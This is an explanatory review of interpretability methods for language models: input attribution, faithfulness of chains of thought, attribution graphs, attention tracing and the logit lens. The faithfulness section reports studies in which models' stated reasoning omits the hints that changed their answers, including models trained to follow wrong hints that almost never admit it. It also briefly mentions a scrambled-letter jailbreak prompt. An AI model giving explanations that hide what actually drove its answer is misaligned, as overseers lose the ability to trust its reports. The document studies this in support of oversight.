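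To test the scores, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-ranked parts of each document, up to 20% of its tokens, and measured how much the result changed. MExGen's version of LIME beat PartitionSHAP, the standard SHAP algorithm for text, on seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The largest gap was for Llama 3 8B answering questions about short passages, where MExGen's LIME scored 56.4 and PartitionSHAP scored 38.5. MExGen's leave-one-out version scored 54.9 on the same task, which suggests that choosing sensible units of text matters more than using a sophisticated formula. The test favours methods of this kind because it also works by removing text.

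In the human evaluation, Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed news summaries with highlighted source text to 88 machine learning practitioners at a technology company. When asked which highlights better explained how the model had produced the summary, 57% chose those based on BERTScore and 35% chose those based on the model's own probabilities, although the probabilities had given more consistent results in the automated tests. The participants couldn't see what the model had computed, so their answers measure how convincing the highlights looked.

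Even a few hundred calls per explanation can become expensive. *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes running the altered prompts on a cheaper model. A developer first tests the cheaper model on a sample of up to 50 inputs, and accepts it only if a statistical test shows that its explanations are on average at least 90% as accurate as the expensive model's. For each later input, the developer uses the cheaper model's explanation if both models give the same answer, and otherwise generates the explanation with the expensive model.

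Liu and colleagues report over 90% of the accuracy at 9.5% of the cost. With LIME, using cheap models through an API cut the cost of explaining GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by an average factor of 8.7 for classifying the sentiment of film reviews, but only 3.4 for exam questions. The cheap models' explanations also helped repair prompts. Liu and colleagues planted misleading examples in GPT-4o's prompts until its accuracy on sentiment fell below 80%. Removing the examples flagged by a cheap model's explanations raised accuracy to 94.0%, compared with 94.2% using GPT-4o's own explanations and 87.1% when examples were deleted at random.

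Accuracy here means how well an explanation predicts the expensive model's outputs on altered versions of the prompt. Two models can produce the same outputs through different computations. The method also guarantees quality only on average, and on any one prompt, two models may give the same answer because of different words. Proxies are therefore reasonable for shortening prompts but weak for investigating a single important decision.

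### Highlights taken from attention heads

None of these tests shows whether an answer actually came from the highlighted text. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts where the answer shows which source the model used. One passage falsely states that Newport County, a Welsh football club, has its headquarters in Ankara. If a model that would otherwise answer "Newport" now answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage. Other prompts contain two false passages that name different cities, so the answer shows which passage the model used.

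They also tested a method of their own, MechLight, which turns internal activity into highlights. It computes how much each attention head directly adds to the logit of the model's answer minus the logit of its competitor:

score = r · (u_answer − u_competitor)

Here r is what the head adds to the residual stream when the model answers, and each u is a token's unembedding weights, as before. MechLight picks the head with the highest score and highlights the words that head attends to most. If a head adds 3 to "Ankara" and −1 to "Newport", it scores 4, and a high attention weight on "Ankara" in the passage becomes the explanation.

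When the model was given two passages, MechLight's highlights removed 24.9% of the uncertainty about which one it had used, compared with 17.9% for replacing tokens one at a time. MechLight also ranked the answer's own token highest on average. When the model was given one passage that contradicted what it had learned in training, replacing tokens did slightly better, removing 19.8% of the uncertainty about whether the model had relied on the passage, compared with 16.5% for MechLight. Integrated gradients and a simpler attention method removed about 9% of that uncertainty.

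These numbers are modest, and they come from short questions with one-word answers and models of at most 7 billion parameters. All the methods got worse as passages got longer. They were also biased by position. Integrated gradients and token replacement favoured the passage nearer the question, while the two attention-based methods favoured the earlier one. Sun and colleagues examined 200 cases in which the top five highlights had missed the copied answer, and often found the highlights on words such as "The", on punctuation or on the question itself.

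MechLight's design also has weaknesses. Later layers can cancel what a head adds, and a large attention weight doesn't prove that the information affected the answer. The method chooses its head according to whether the model answered from the passage or from memory, and this choice may help the highlights distinguish the two cases. MechLight is still a useful middle ground because it uses the model's internals to choose the evidence but presents it as highlighted words that anyone can read. Tracing how one internal feature influences another requires more complex methods.

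### Asking the model for its reasons

Highlights show where to look but give no reasons. A language model can give reasons in ordinary sentences, either after it has answered or in a chain of thought beforehand. The model generates its answer partly from the chain of thought, whereas an explanation written afterwards can't have influenced the answer. Sun (2026) points out in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* that either kind of text can be readable and persuasive without being faithful.

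Researchers usually test faithfulness with hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change. They then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint:

mention rate = answers that switched and mention the hint / all answers that switched

If a model switches its answer on 200 questions and mentions the hint in 50 of them, the rate is 25%. Models sample their words at random, so some answers would have changed even without the hint, and careful studies correct for this.

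Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 several solved examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions and to write plausible arguments for it. Biases of this kind lowered accuracy by as much as 36%. The researchers reviewed 426 explanations for biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

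Those models wrote a chain of thought because the prompt asked for one. Newer reasoning models learn through training to work at length before answering, which could have made their reasoning more faithful. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested this with six kinds of hint, including a professor's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Claude's unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than its faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. The team also trained models in environments that rewarded following a wrong hint. The models learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

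Results from 2026 vary much more. *Lie to Me* (2026) used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found mention rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a developer who sees only the answers would miss most acknowledgements. The measured rate also depends on how researchers count. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 reasoning texts and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. A ten-point difference between studies may therefore be weak evidence that the models differ.

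Explanations written after the answer do worse. In Eftekharizadeh's September 2026 experiment, which tested such explanations, three of four models almost never cited the "expert" whose opinion had swayed them. Without that opinion, the three main models picked the wrong option the expert favored on only about 22% of the 2,116 questions. These three models had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger models may mention such influences more often.

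An explanation that omits a hint the model used is incomplete, but the reasons it does give may still be true. Mentioning a hint is also weaker evidence of the hint's influence than it seems, since a model can mention a hint that made no difference to its answer.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59

In one case, researchers could compare a model's explanation with evidence about its internal activity. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "36 + 59" with "95" when it doesn't write out any steps. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the total at around 92, and the other worked out that the last digit must be 5, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Later features combined the two results. If the estimate narrows the total to between 88 and 97, for example, 95 is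 the only candidate that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens to get 95.

That is a correct justification of the answer, but it doesn't match the computation the researchers found, probably because the model learned the two skills separately. Its training data contains many explanations of how to carry the one, and it can learn to imitate them without any access to how it adds. Nothing here suggests that the model intended to deceive. The finding depends on a method that studies a more readable substitute for parts of the network, and it covers only one very short calculation. If Claude had written out the carrying before answering, those written steps might have been part of how it reached 95.

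### Why stated reasons can still be useful

An unfaithful explanation can still help someone predict what a model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested this on 18 models by asking an observer to predict each model's answers to altered versions of a question, with and without the model's explanation of its original answer. It measured the gain in accuracy as a share of the possible improvement, so a rise from 70% to 76% is 6 of a possible 30 points, or 20%. Gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Models' explanations of their own answers helped more than explanations other models wrote for them, even stronger ones. But between 5% and 15% of the self-explanations were seriously misleading.

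This is good evidence that models' explanations contain some information about their own behaviour. It doesn't show that the explanations describe the computation behind that behaviour, because a model could have learned what it tends to do without having access to how it does it. The explanations may be enough for a developer who wants to predict the next answer, but one who wants to know why a particular refusal happened needs a second source of evidence when a method is badly misleading in one case out of ten.

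Rerunning the model is one source of explanations. Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked two models to rank the parts of a news article by their importance to a summary the models had written, then tested the rankings by removing the top-ranked parts. The ranking by Granite 3.3, an 8-billion-parameter model from IBM, scored 9.5 on one dataset, compared with 18.9 for MExGen's ranking, which is based on the model's probabilities. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 came closer on a second dataset, where its rankings scored 13.5 to 14.1, still below MExGen's best.

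*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argues that hint experiments make chains of thought look less informative than they are. Copying an answer from a hint takes no reasoning, so a model can do it without writing anything down. METR found that when using a hint required complicated steps, models almost always wrote those steps out. On this view, a chain of thought is most reliable for tasks that a model can't do without it. Refusals and single tool calls often don't need one.

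### A standard for claims about self-explanation

When a model leaves out a hint that changed its answer, the computation that produces the explanation may never use information about the hint, and the model may construct a plausible explanation from the answer alone. Or the hint may influence the explanation without appearing in it. The text looks the same either way, so Eftekharizadeh argues that researchers have to look inside the network and proposes a standard for what should count as evidence there.

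The standard pairs each kind of favourable result with a control that would expose a false positive.

| Result | How it could mislead | Control |
|---|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the effect | They may matter for any fluent text | Components of the same type, layer and general importance |
| Patching activations from the answer into the explanation changes it | Any foreign activations might do the same | Activations from a run with a different hint, and from one with a neutral text |
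| A direction in the activations reveals which option the hint named | The model may not use that direction | A direction fitted to scrambled labels |

Researchers must also choose where to intervene before they see any results, run the final test only once, and check that the real and control interventions change the activations by similar amounts. This check is necessary because directions of equal length can still change the activations by different amounts.

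A result that fails its control leaves the claim "not established" rather than disproved, since the hint might act through some other part of the network. Passing the control is necessary to establish the claim, but not sufficient. In the three models at the centre of the study, every favourable result failed its control. A fourth model passed on one measure, but the real and control interventions had changed its activations by different amounts. The comparison had also changed both the option that the hint named and whether the hint agreed with the model's answer. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass together with these problems and leaves open whether models draw on the real cause of an answer when they explain it.

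## Tracing the computation behind one token

The evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths came from an attribution graph, a diagram showing which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. Anthropic published the method in two papers in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build the graphs and measure their accuracy, mainly on an 18-layer research model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies them to Haiku.

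Each graph explains a single token. Most of its nodes are features, and the number on each arrow is one node's contribution to another. These contributions add up exactly, but this takes some preparation because a transformer contains nonlinear steps that don't split into separate contributions.

### Replacing the MLPs with readable features

A sparse autoencoder reconstructs its own input. It can show that an "Italy" feature is active before an MLP and a "Rome" feature after it, but not how the MLP's nonlinear function connects the two. A transcoder instead predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so researchers can replace the MLP with it and trace influence through its features.

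Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With x(ℓ) for the residual vector at layer ℓ, the encoder computes the feature activations a(ℓ):

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

Each row of the matrix W_enc is the direction that one feature responds to. JumpReLU turns values below a threshold into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The decoder then predicts the MLP's output y(ℓ) by adding up everything that features at this layer and earlier layers write to it:

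ŷ(ℓ) = Σₖ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), for k from 1 to ℓ

Training makes this quantity as small as possible:

Σ ‖ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)‖² + λ Σ tanh(c × ‖d‖ × a)

The first sum runs over layers and measures the error. The second runs over features, where a is a feature's activation, d is the list of everything its decoder writes, and λ and c are constants. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one, and the penalty mostly limits how many features are active. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each token. Haiku's had 30 million, with 235 active.

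Letting features write to many layers shortens the explanations, because models often amplify the same information layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The CLT collapsed these into features in layer 1. But the original model may go through the steps that the CLT skips. The longer graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced one another, an interaction the CLT's graph doesn't show.

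### An exact copy for one prompt

When Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model with the CLT, the resulting model chose the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Even so, a substitute that disagrees with the original half the time can't explain the original's answers. Small errors in early layers change the input to later layers, where the errors grow.

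For each prompt they want to explain, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, save its attention weights and the scaling factors from layer normalisation, and hold these fixed. Then they add a correction at every layer and token position, equal to the part of the MLP's output that the CLT missed:

error(ℓ) = y(ℓ) − ŷ(ℓ)

The local replacement model now gives exactly the same logits as the original on this prompt. It would do so even with a useless CLT, because the corrections would then supply the MLPs' entire output, so the match is no evidence that the explanation is right. A better test is how much of the MLPs' output the corrections supply.

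With attention held fixed, the model also only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds between one feature's output and the next feature's input. Each feature's input is therefore the exact sum of contributions from earlier nodes.

### Computing the edges

An attribution graph has nodes for the prompt's token embeddings, the active features, the error corrections and the most likely output tokens. The edge from a source feature s to a target t is the source's activation times a weight:

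A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

w(s→t) = Σ_ℓ d_s(ℓ)ᵀ J(ℓ) e_t

Here d_s(ℓ) is the vector that s writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the direction that t responds to. The matrix J(ℓ) describes how the residual stream and the fixed attention heads carry a vector from the source's position to the target's. The sum runs from the source's layer to the layer just before the target's. Edges from embeddings and errors have the same form but omit the activation. Error nodes have no incoming edges, because nothing in the graph explains where they come from.

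Suppose the graph for "The capital of Italy is" had just three features and one error node. The "Italy" feature has an activation of 4, and the "capital" feature has an activation of 2. Each gets all its input from the matching word in the prompt. The third feature, "say Rome", is active at the last position.

| From | To | Calculation | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | say Rome | 4 × 0.5 | 2 |
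| capital | say Rome | 2 × 1 | 2 |
| error | say Rome | fixed | 1 |
| say Rome | logit for "Rome" | 5 × 1.2 | 6 |
| Italy | logit for "Rome" | 4 × 0.5 | 2 |
| error | logit for "Rome" | fixed | 2 |

The three edges into "say Rome" add up to 5. If its threshold is 1, its activation is also 5, which gives the 6 in the fourth row. The edges into the logit add up to 10.

A researcher can test the graph's predictions by removing the "Italy" feature. The activation of "say Rome" should fall from 5 to 3, reducing its contribution to the logit from 6 to 3.6. The "Italy" feature's direct contribution of 2 would also disappear, so the total should fall from 10 to 5.6.

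The same numbers show how much of the output the graph leaves unexplained. The error node supplies 20% of the logit's input directly. It supplies another 12% through "say Rome", which gets 20% of its input from the error node and supplies 60% of the logit's input. So 32% of the influence on the output starts at the error node, and the other 68% starts at words in the prompt. This gives the graph a replacement score of 0.68. *Cross-Layer TopK*, a November 2026 paper on training CLTs, defines this score as the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error.

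The completeness score is the average share of each node's immediate input that comes from readable nodes rather than errors, weighted by the node's influence on the output. A node with some error input still gets partial credit. The weights are 1 for the logit, 0.6 for "say Rome", 0.44 for "Italy" and 0.24 for "capital". The logit and "say Rome" get 80% of their input from readable nodes, while "Italy" and "capital" get all of it from them, so the score is (0.8 + 0.48 + 0.44 + 0.24) / 2.28, or 0.86.

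### Pruning and grouping

The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To find the important ones, the software ignores plus and minus signs and converts the edges into each node into shares that add up to one. With these shares in a matrix A, the total influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. In the example, the influence of "Italy" on the logit is 0.2 directly plus 0.6 × 0.4 through "say Rome", or 0.44. The software keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the total, then prunes the edges between them. Because it ignores signs, a feature that pushes against the output can rank as high as one that pushes for it.

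Pruning usually leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the explained behaviour by 20%. Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one prompt, in which the model completes the acronym of "The International Advanced Security Group".

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

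A person then reads texts that activate the remaining features, names each feature, and groups similar ones into "supernodes". In another acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three as one. Grouping is often necessary because the features are very specific. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

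This step depends on human judgement, and Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method good enough to do it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering technique to reduce the work. The names given to features can also be wrong. Even in arithmetic, where researchers can check a feature on every possible sum, they at first thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

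### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". A person would probably think of Texas first and then of its capital. A model might do the same, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training data, and both methods would produce the same output.

Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in the graph. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that promote naming a capital. Together, the Texas and capital features activated "say Austin" features, which raised the logit for "Austin". Dallas features also connected directly to "Austin", bypassing Texas.

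The graph describes the local replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph by changing activations in Haiku itself. They had named and grouped the features before they saw any results. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made Haiku give answers that weren't capitals.

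For a stronger test, the researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and recorded which features stood for California. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

A memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain that answer. Some later part of the network must look up a capital using whichever state is represented at that point. The swap doesn't show how much the Texas step contributed to the original answer, because the direct route was also active. Some swaps with places that aren't US states also worked but required stronger changes.

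Attribution graphs can also find a cause in an unexpected place. Haiku completed a couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The graph traced this word back to the line break before the second line, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the last word. Changing these features altered the final word only when the researchers changed them at the line break. They found such features in about half of the poems they examined. Input attribution, which leaves out words of the prompt, might have identified "grab it" as important, but it couldn't have revealed that the model already represented the rhyme at the line break.

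### What the intervention tests prove

Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is automatic. The researchers suppress a feature by changing the MLP outputs over a range of layers while keeping attention fixed. An edge is calculated from the same weights, so its direct effect on the next feature is nearly certain to appear. If a graph shows Dallas activating Texas and Texas activating "say Austin", a drop in the Texas features after suppressing Dallas is weak evidence for the graph. Effects further along are more useful. Lindsey and colleagues give the most weight to changes in the model's output, so the output "Sacramento" is more convincing than the weaker Texas features.

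The interventions are also forceful. Setting features to zero often isn't enough to change the answer, so the researchers usually set them to a negative multiple of their original value. They think this is necessary because the features capture only part of each mechanism. They also tend to report the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect.

The results of an intervention can only partly match an explanation. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6 in "36 + 59", Haiku answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 should likewise have given 92, because 6 plus 6 is 12, but Haiku answered 91.

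### How accurate the graphs are

For one representative prompt, which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Most of the important nodes got most of their input from readable sources, but 39% of the influence on the output led back to an error. Using a separate transcoder for each layer lowered the completeness score only slightly, to 0.78, but cut the replacement score to 0.37. Separate transcoders make the paths longer, which adds steps at which an error can enter.

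*CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for training CLTs, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The models and prompts differ, so the higher scores don't directly measure progress. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) provides a fairer comparison. Letting layers share a budget of 360 active features per token, instead of giving each layer a fixed number, raised the replacement score by 0.04 on the same 100 prompts.

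A replacement model can get better at imitating the original model's outputs while its graphs get worse. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce a joint account of replications on open models by researchers from five organisations. In one experiment on GPT-2, further training reduced a standard measure of the gap between the replacement's output probabilities and the original's from 0.33 to 0.20, but it also lowered the graphs' replacement score from 0.723 to 0.705.

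Neither score measures whether the original model works as the graph describes. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured how much each later feature changed. The graphs' predictions and the measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would mean the graphs ranked every effect correctly and 0 would mean there was no relation. Graphs are therefore a good guide to which features matter to which others. But the correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted sizes of the effects are accurate, and some of it probably comes from the automatic agreement.

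Another test compared how the same change affected later layers in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The differences grew in later layers, and the sizes of the changes diverged much more than their directions. A claim that one feature affects another feature two layers later is therefore safer than a claim about a chain of effects through the whole network.

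Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even there the researchers think they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The one-quarter figure is their own rough judgement, but it may be the most relevant number for a developer trying to explain one puzzling output, who can't choose a different prompt when the graph is uninformative.

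### What the graphs leave out

Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from the earlier word "Sally" to the output, which shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" was in the prompt. Attention heads most likely carried information from that word, and not from "visiting" or "sad", because "Sally" had followed "Aunt" earlier in the prompt. The graph can't show this because it takes the attention weights as given.

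The same gap is more serious in a multiple-choice question. The researchers asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, and Haiku chose B. The graph traced this answer back to the letter B in the list of options but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

A different problem is that a graph contains only active features, although inactive ones can also help explain an answer. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default when it responds to a user. Features for familiar people and facts suppress them. Haiku answers that Michael Jordan plays basketball partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive, and the graph omits this. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that Haiku invented one answer because a researcher's name was familiar enough to suppress these features, although the model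 couldn't name a paper by that person.

Nearly all of the tens of millions of inactive features are irrelevant to any given prompt. The researchers found the relevant ones by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a known name such as "Michael Jordan" and one with an unknown name such as "Michael Batkin", and focusing on features active in at least one prompt of each pair. This works only if someone already suspects what might have been suppressed.

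Error nodes can also make up most of a graph. In one test, a prompt asked for a macro that searches for passwords, with the request's letters scrambled and oddly capitalised to get past the model's safety training. Haiku refused. The graph had refusal-related features where the response began, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source. The CLT had learned from ordinary text and did badly on text this strange. Developers will probably meet this problem often, because the outputs they most want to explain tend to follow unusual prompts.

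### Adding attention to the graphs

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover attention. A head's attention score for two positions depends on the residual vector at each. If x_q is the vector at the position that attends and x_k the vector at the position it attends to, the score is x_qᵀ W x_k, where W combines the head's query and key matrices. Writing both vectors as sums of features turns the score into a sum over pairs of features:

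score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ (vᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Each v is a feature's direction, and each a is that feature's activation. If two features have activations of 3 and 2 and their directions give a product of 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. Listing the largest terms shows which combinations of features led the head to attend to that position.

A model has many heads, so the researchers also needed to know which ones mattered for a given edge. For an edge from feature s to feature t, the contribution of head h is

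a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) × attention_h(p_s, p_t)

where V_h and O_h are the matrices that the head applies to the information it moves, and the last factor is its attention weight from the target's position to the source's. Calculating this for a CLT would be impractical, because its edges can span many layers and pass through several heads in a row. With 64 heads in each layer and the option of bypassing them, there are 65³ = 274,625 possible routes across just three layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one. The disadvantage is that edges through the MLPs are no longer linear, and they may reflect quirks of one prompt.

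The new graphs showed that Haiku predicted the second "Sally" in two steps. First, some heads attended from "Sally" back to "Aunt" because features for a first name matched features for a title, and these heads marked "Sally" as the name of an aunt. Then, at the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers stopped these heads from matching on the "name of an aunt or uncle" features, Haiku predicted common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

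In the multiple-choice question, "correct answer" features were active on the option containing 1945. Certain heads tend to attend to such features, especially when the context calls for choosing an option. Experiments that moved the features to other options supported this account. Error nodes hid the earlier steps, so it remained unclear how the model had worked out that 1945 was correct.

Kamath and colleagues also used the method to study how Haiku answers whether a banana is yellow. They found that some heads attended strongly when the colour and the fruit matched, and others did so when they clashed. Replacing the "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers had guessed that the model might first recall the colour of bananas and then compare it with "yellow", but they found no clear evidence of this. The same heads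 seemed to check whether 18 + 5 = 23, again with no clear sign that the model had calculated the sum first.

A head's attention weights add up to one, so the head may attend to "Sally" either because the score there is high or because the scores elsewhere are low. The method gives the scores at every position, but researchers still have to search by hand for the low scores that mattered.

Other groups make attention itself easier to read. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces each attention layer with thousands of simpler heads, only a few of which are active at a time. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* combines these heads with transcoders in graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and lists the pairs of features behind each head's attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention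 via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains GPT-2 further so that it uses fewer attention connections. Across ten graphs, accounting for 90% of the attention-based influence took 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original model. However, these graphs explain the retrained GPT-2, which may not produce an answer the same way as the original.

### Tracing attention without a replacement model

All of these graphs depend on a substitute for part of the model, except those of Kamath and colleagues, which still depend on trained autoencoders. *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) presents ACC++, where ACC stands for attention-causal communication. This method works directly on the original model and needs only one run of the prompt.

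The method starts with a head that attends from one token to another. A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits the head's combined query and key matrix into pairs of directions. Apart from a scaling factor, the attention score becomes

score = Σₖ σₖ (x_q · uₖ)(x_k · vₖ)

where uₖ and vₖ are the k-th pair of directions and σₖ is its strength. Since each residual vector is a sum of what earlier parts of the model wrote to it, ACC++ can split the score further and measure what each part wrote along each direction. Franco and colleagues call these pieces signals.

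ACC++ then ranks the signals with integrated gradients. It applies the method to the attention weight after the softmax, so the ranking accounts for competition from other tokens. Next it removes the top-ranked signals one at a time, recalculating the weight each time, until the weight drops below a chosen threshold. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to "Dallas" and the threshold is 50%. If removing the top signal lowers the weight to 62% and removing the next lowers it to 45%, ACC++ identifies those two signals as the cause. It then repeats the process on the heads that wrote them. The trace begins with the parts of the model that directly affect the answer's logit and ends when there is no earlier attention left to explain.

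Franco and colleagues also traced the Dallas prompt, in a different model from Haiku. In their graph, the MLP in layer 17 writes a signal at the last word, "is", that causes a head in layer 18 to attend to "Dallas". The head then moves information about Austin to the last position. This is more specific than Lindsey and colleagues' diagram, which doesn't identify the heads involved. But ACC++ doesn't trace the computation inside MLPs, so it can show that layer 17 wrote the signal but not why. Transcoders were designed to explain this kind of step. The threshold is also a rule of thumb. Another language model proposes and judges the signals' descriptions, so Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive rather than conclusive.

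*Query Circuits*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, also searches the original model for the path behind one answer. It argues that this makes the explanation more faithful than one based on a substitute model.

### Different circuits for one simple task

Researchers have often looked for a single circuit, or set of connected parts, behind each ability. A common test case is a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Franco and colleagues wrote 3,000 such sentences, 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. They ran ACC++ separately on every sentence that a model completed correctly.

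The distance between two prompts' circuits was calculated as one minus the share of connections they had in common. If two circuits have 40 connections each and share 20, there are 60 different connections in total, and the distance is 1 − 20/60, or 0.67. A connection counted as shared only if it also carried the same signal in both circuits.

No single circuit handled all the prompts in any of the three models tested. In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two groups according to which name came first. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, they grouped mainly by wording. In Gemma-2 2B, they followed either pattern only weakly.

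GPT-2 often used the same parts for both name orders but sent them different information. In both cases, one head in layer 9 moved the right name to the end of the sentence. When the right name came second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads marked "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the head in layer 9 attended to that mark. When the right name came first, this cue didn't help, and the head relied on more general signals about repeated and parallel words.

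A developer who knows how a model usually handles a task therefore can't assume that it handled a particular prompt the same way. But the circuits did form groups, at least in the two smaller models, so an explanation of one prompt may also apply to others with the same structure. Franco and colleagues traced only the prompts that the models got right, so it is unknown whether the explanation would also apply to a mistake.

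## Translating internal states into words

An attribution graph becomes readable only after someone has studied example texts and named the features. Several other methods turn an activation into words without this step. Their output ranges from a ranked list of single tokens for the simplest methods to a few paragraphs of English for the most ambitious. In their basic form, they read the network's state at one layer and one token position. They don't trace how the network reached that state, and researchers disagree about whether the words reveal how it affects what the network does next.

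### The logit lens

The oldest of these methods, the logit lens, appeared in 2020 and needs no training. It applies the model's last step, multiplication by the unembedding matrix W_U, to the residual vector h(ℓ) from an earlier layer ℓ, as if the remaining layers didn't exist:

logit lens = softmax(W_U norm(h(ℓ)))

Here, norm is the model's final rescaling step. Suppose a developer applies the method after layer 60 of an 80-layer model, at the last word of "The capital of Italy is". If "Rome" ranks first among the predicted next words, the model had probably computed the answer with 20 layers still to run.

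The logit lens works as well as it does because every layer adds to the same residual vector. But the direction that represents Italy at layer 20 may differ from the one that the unembedding matrix links to the word "Italy". The lens is fairly reliable in the last few layers, while in early layers it often produces lists of unrelated tokens.

### The Jacobian lens

Researchers at Anthropic published a correction for this in July 2026. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change to the residual vector at layer ℓ affects the vector after the final layer. A Jacobian is a table of such sensitivities, with one entry for each pairing of an input number and an output number. The researchers average it over 1,000 prompts and many pairs of positions, then use the result in place of the remaining layers:

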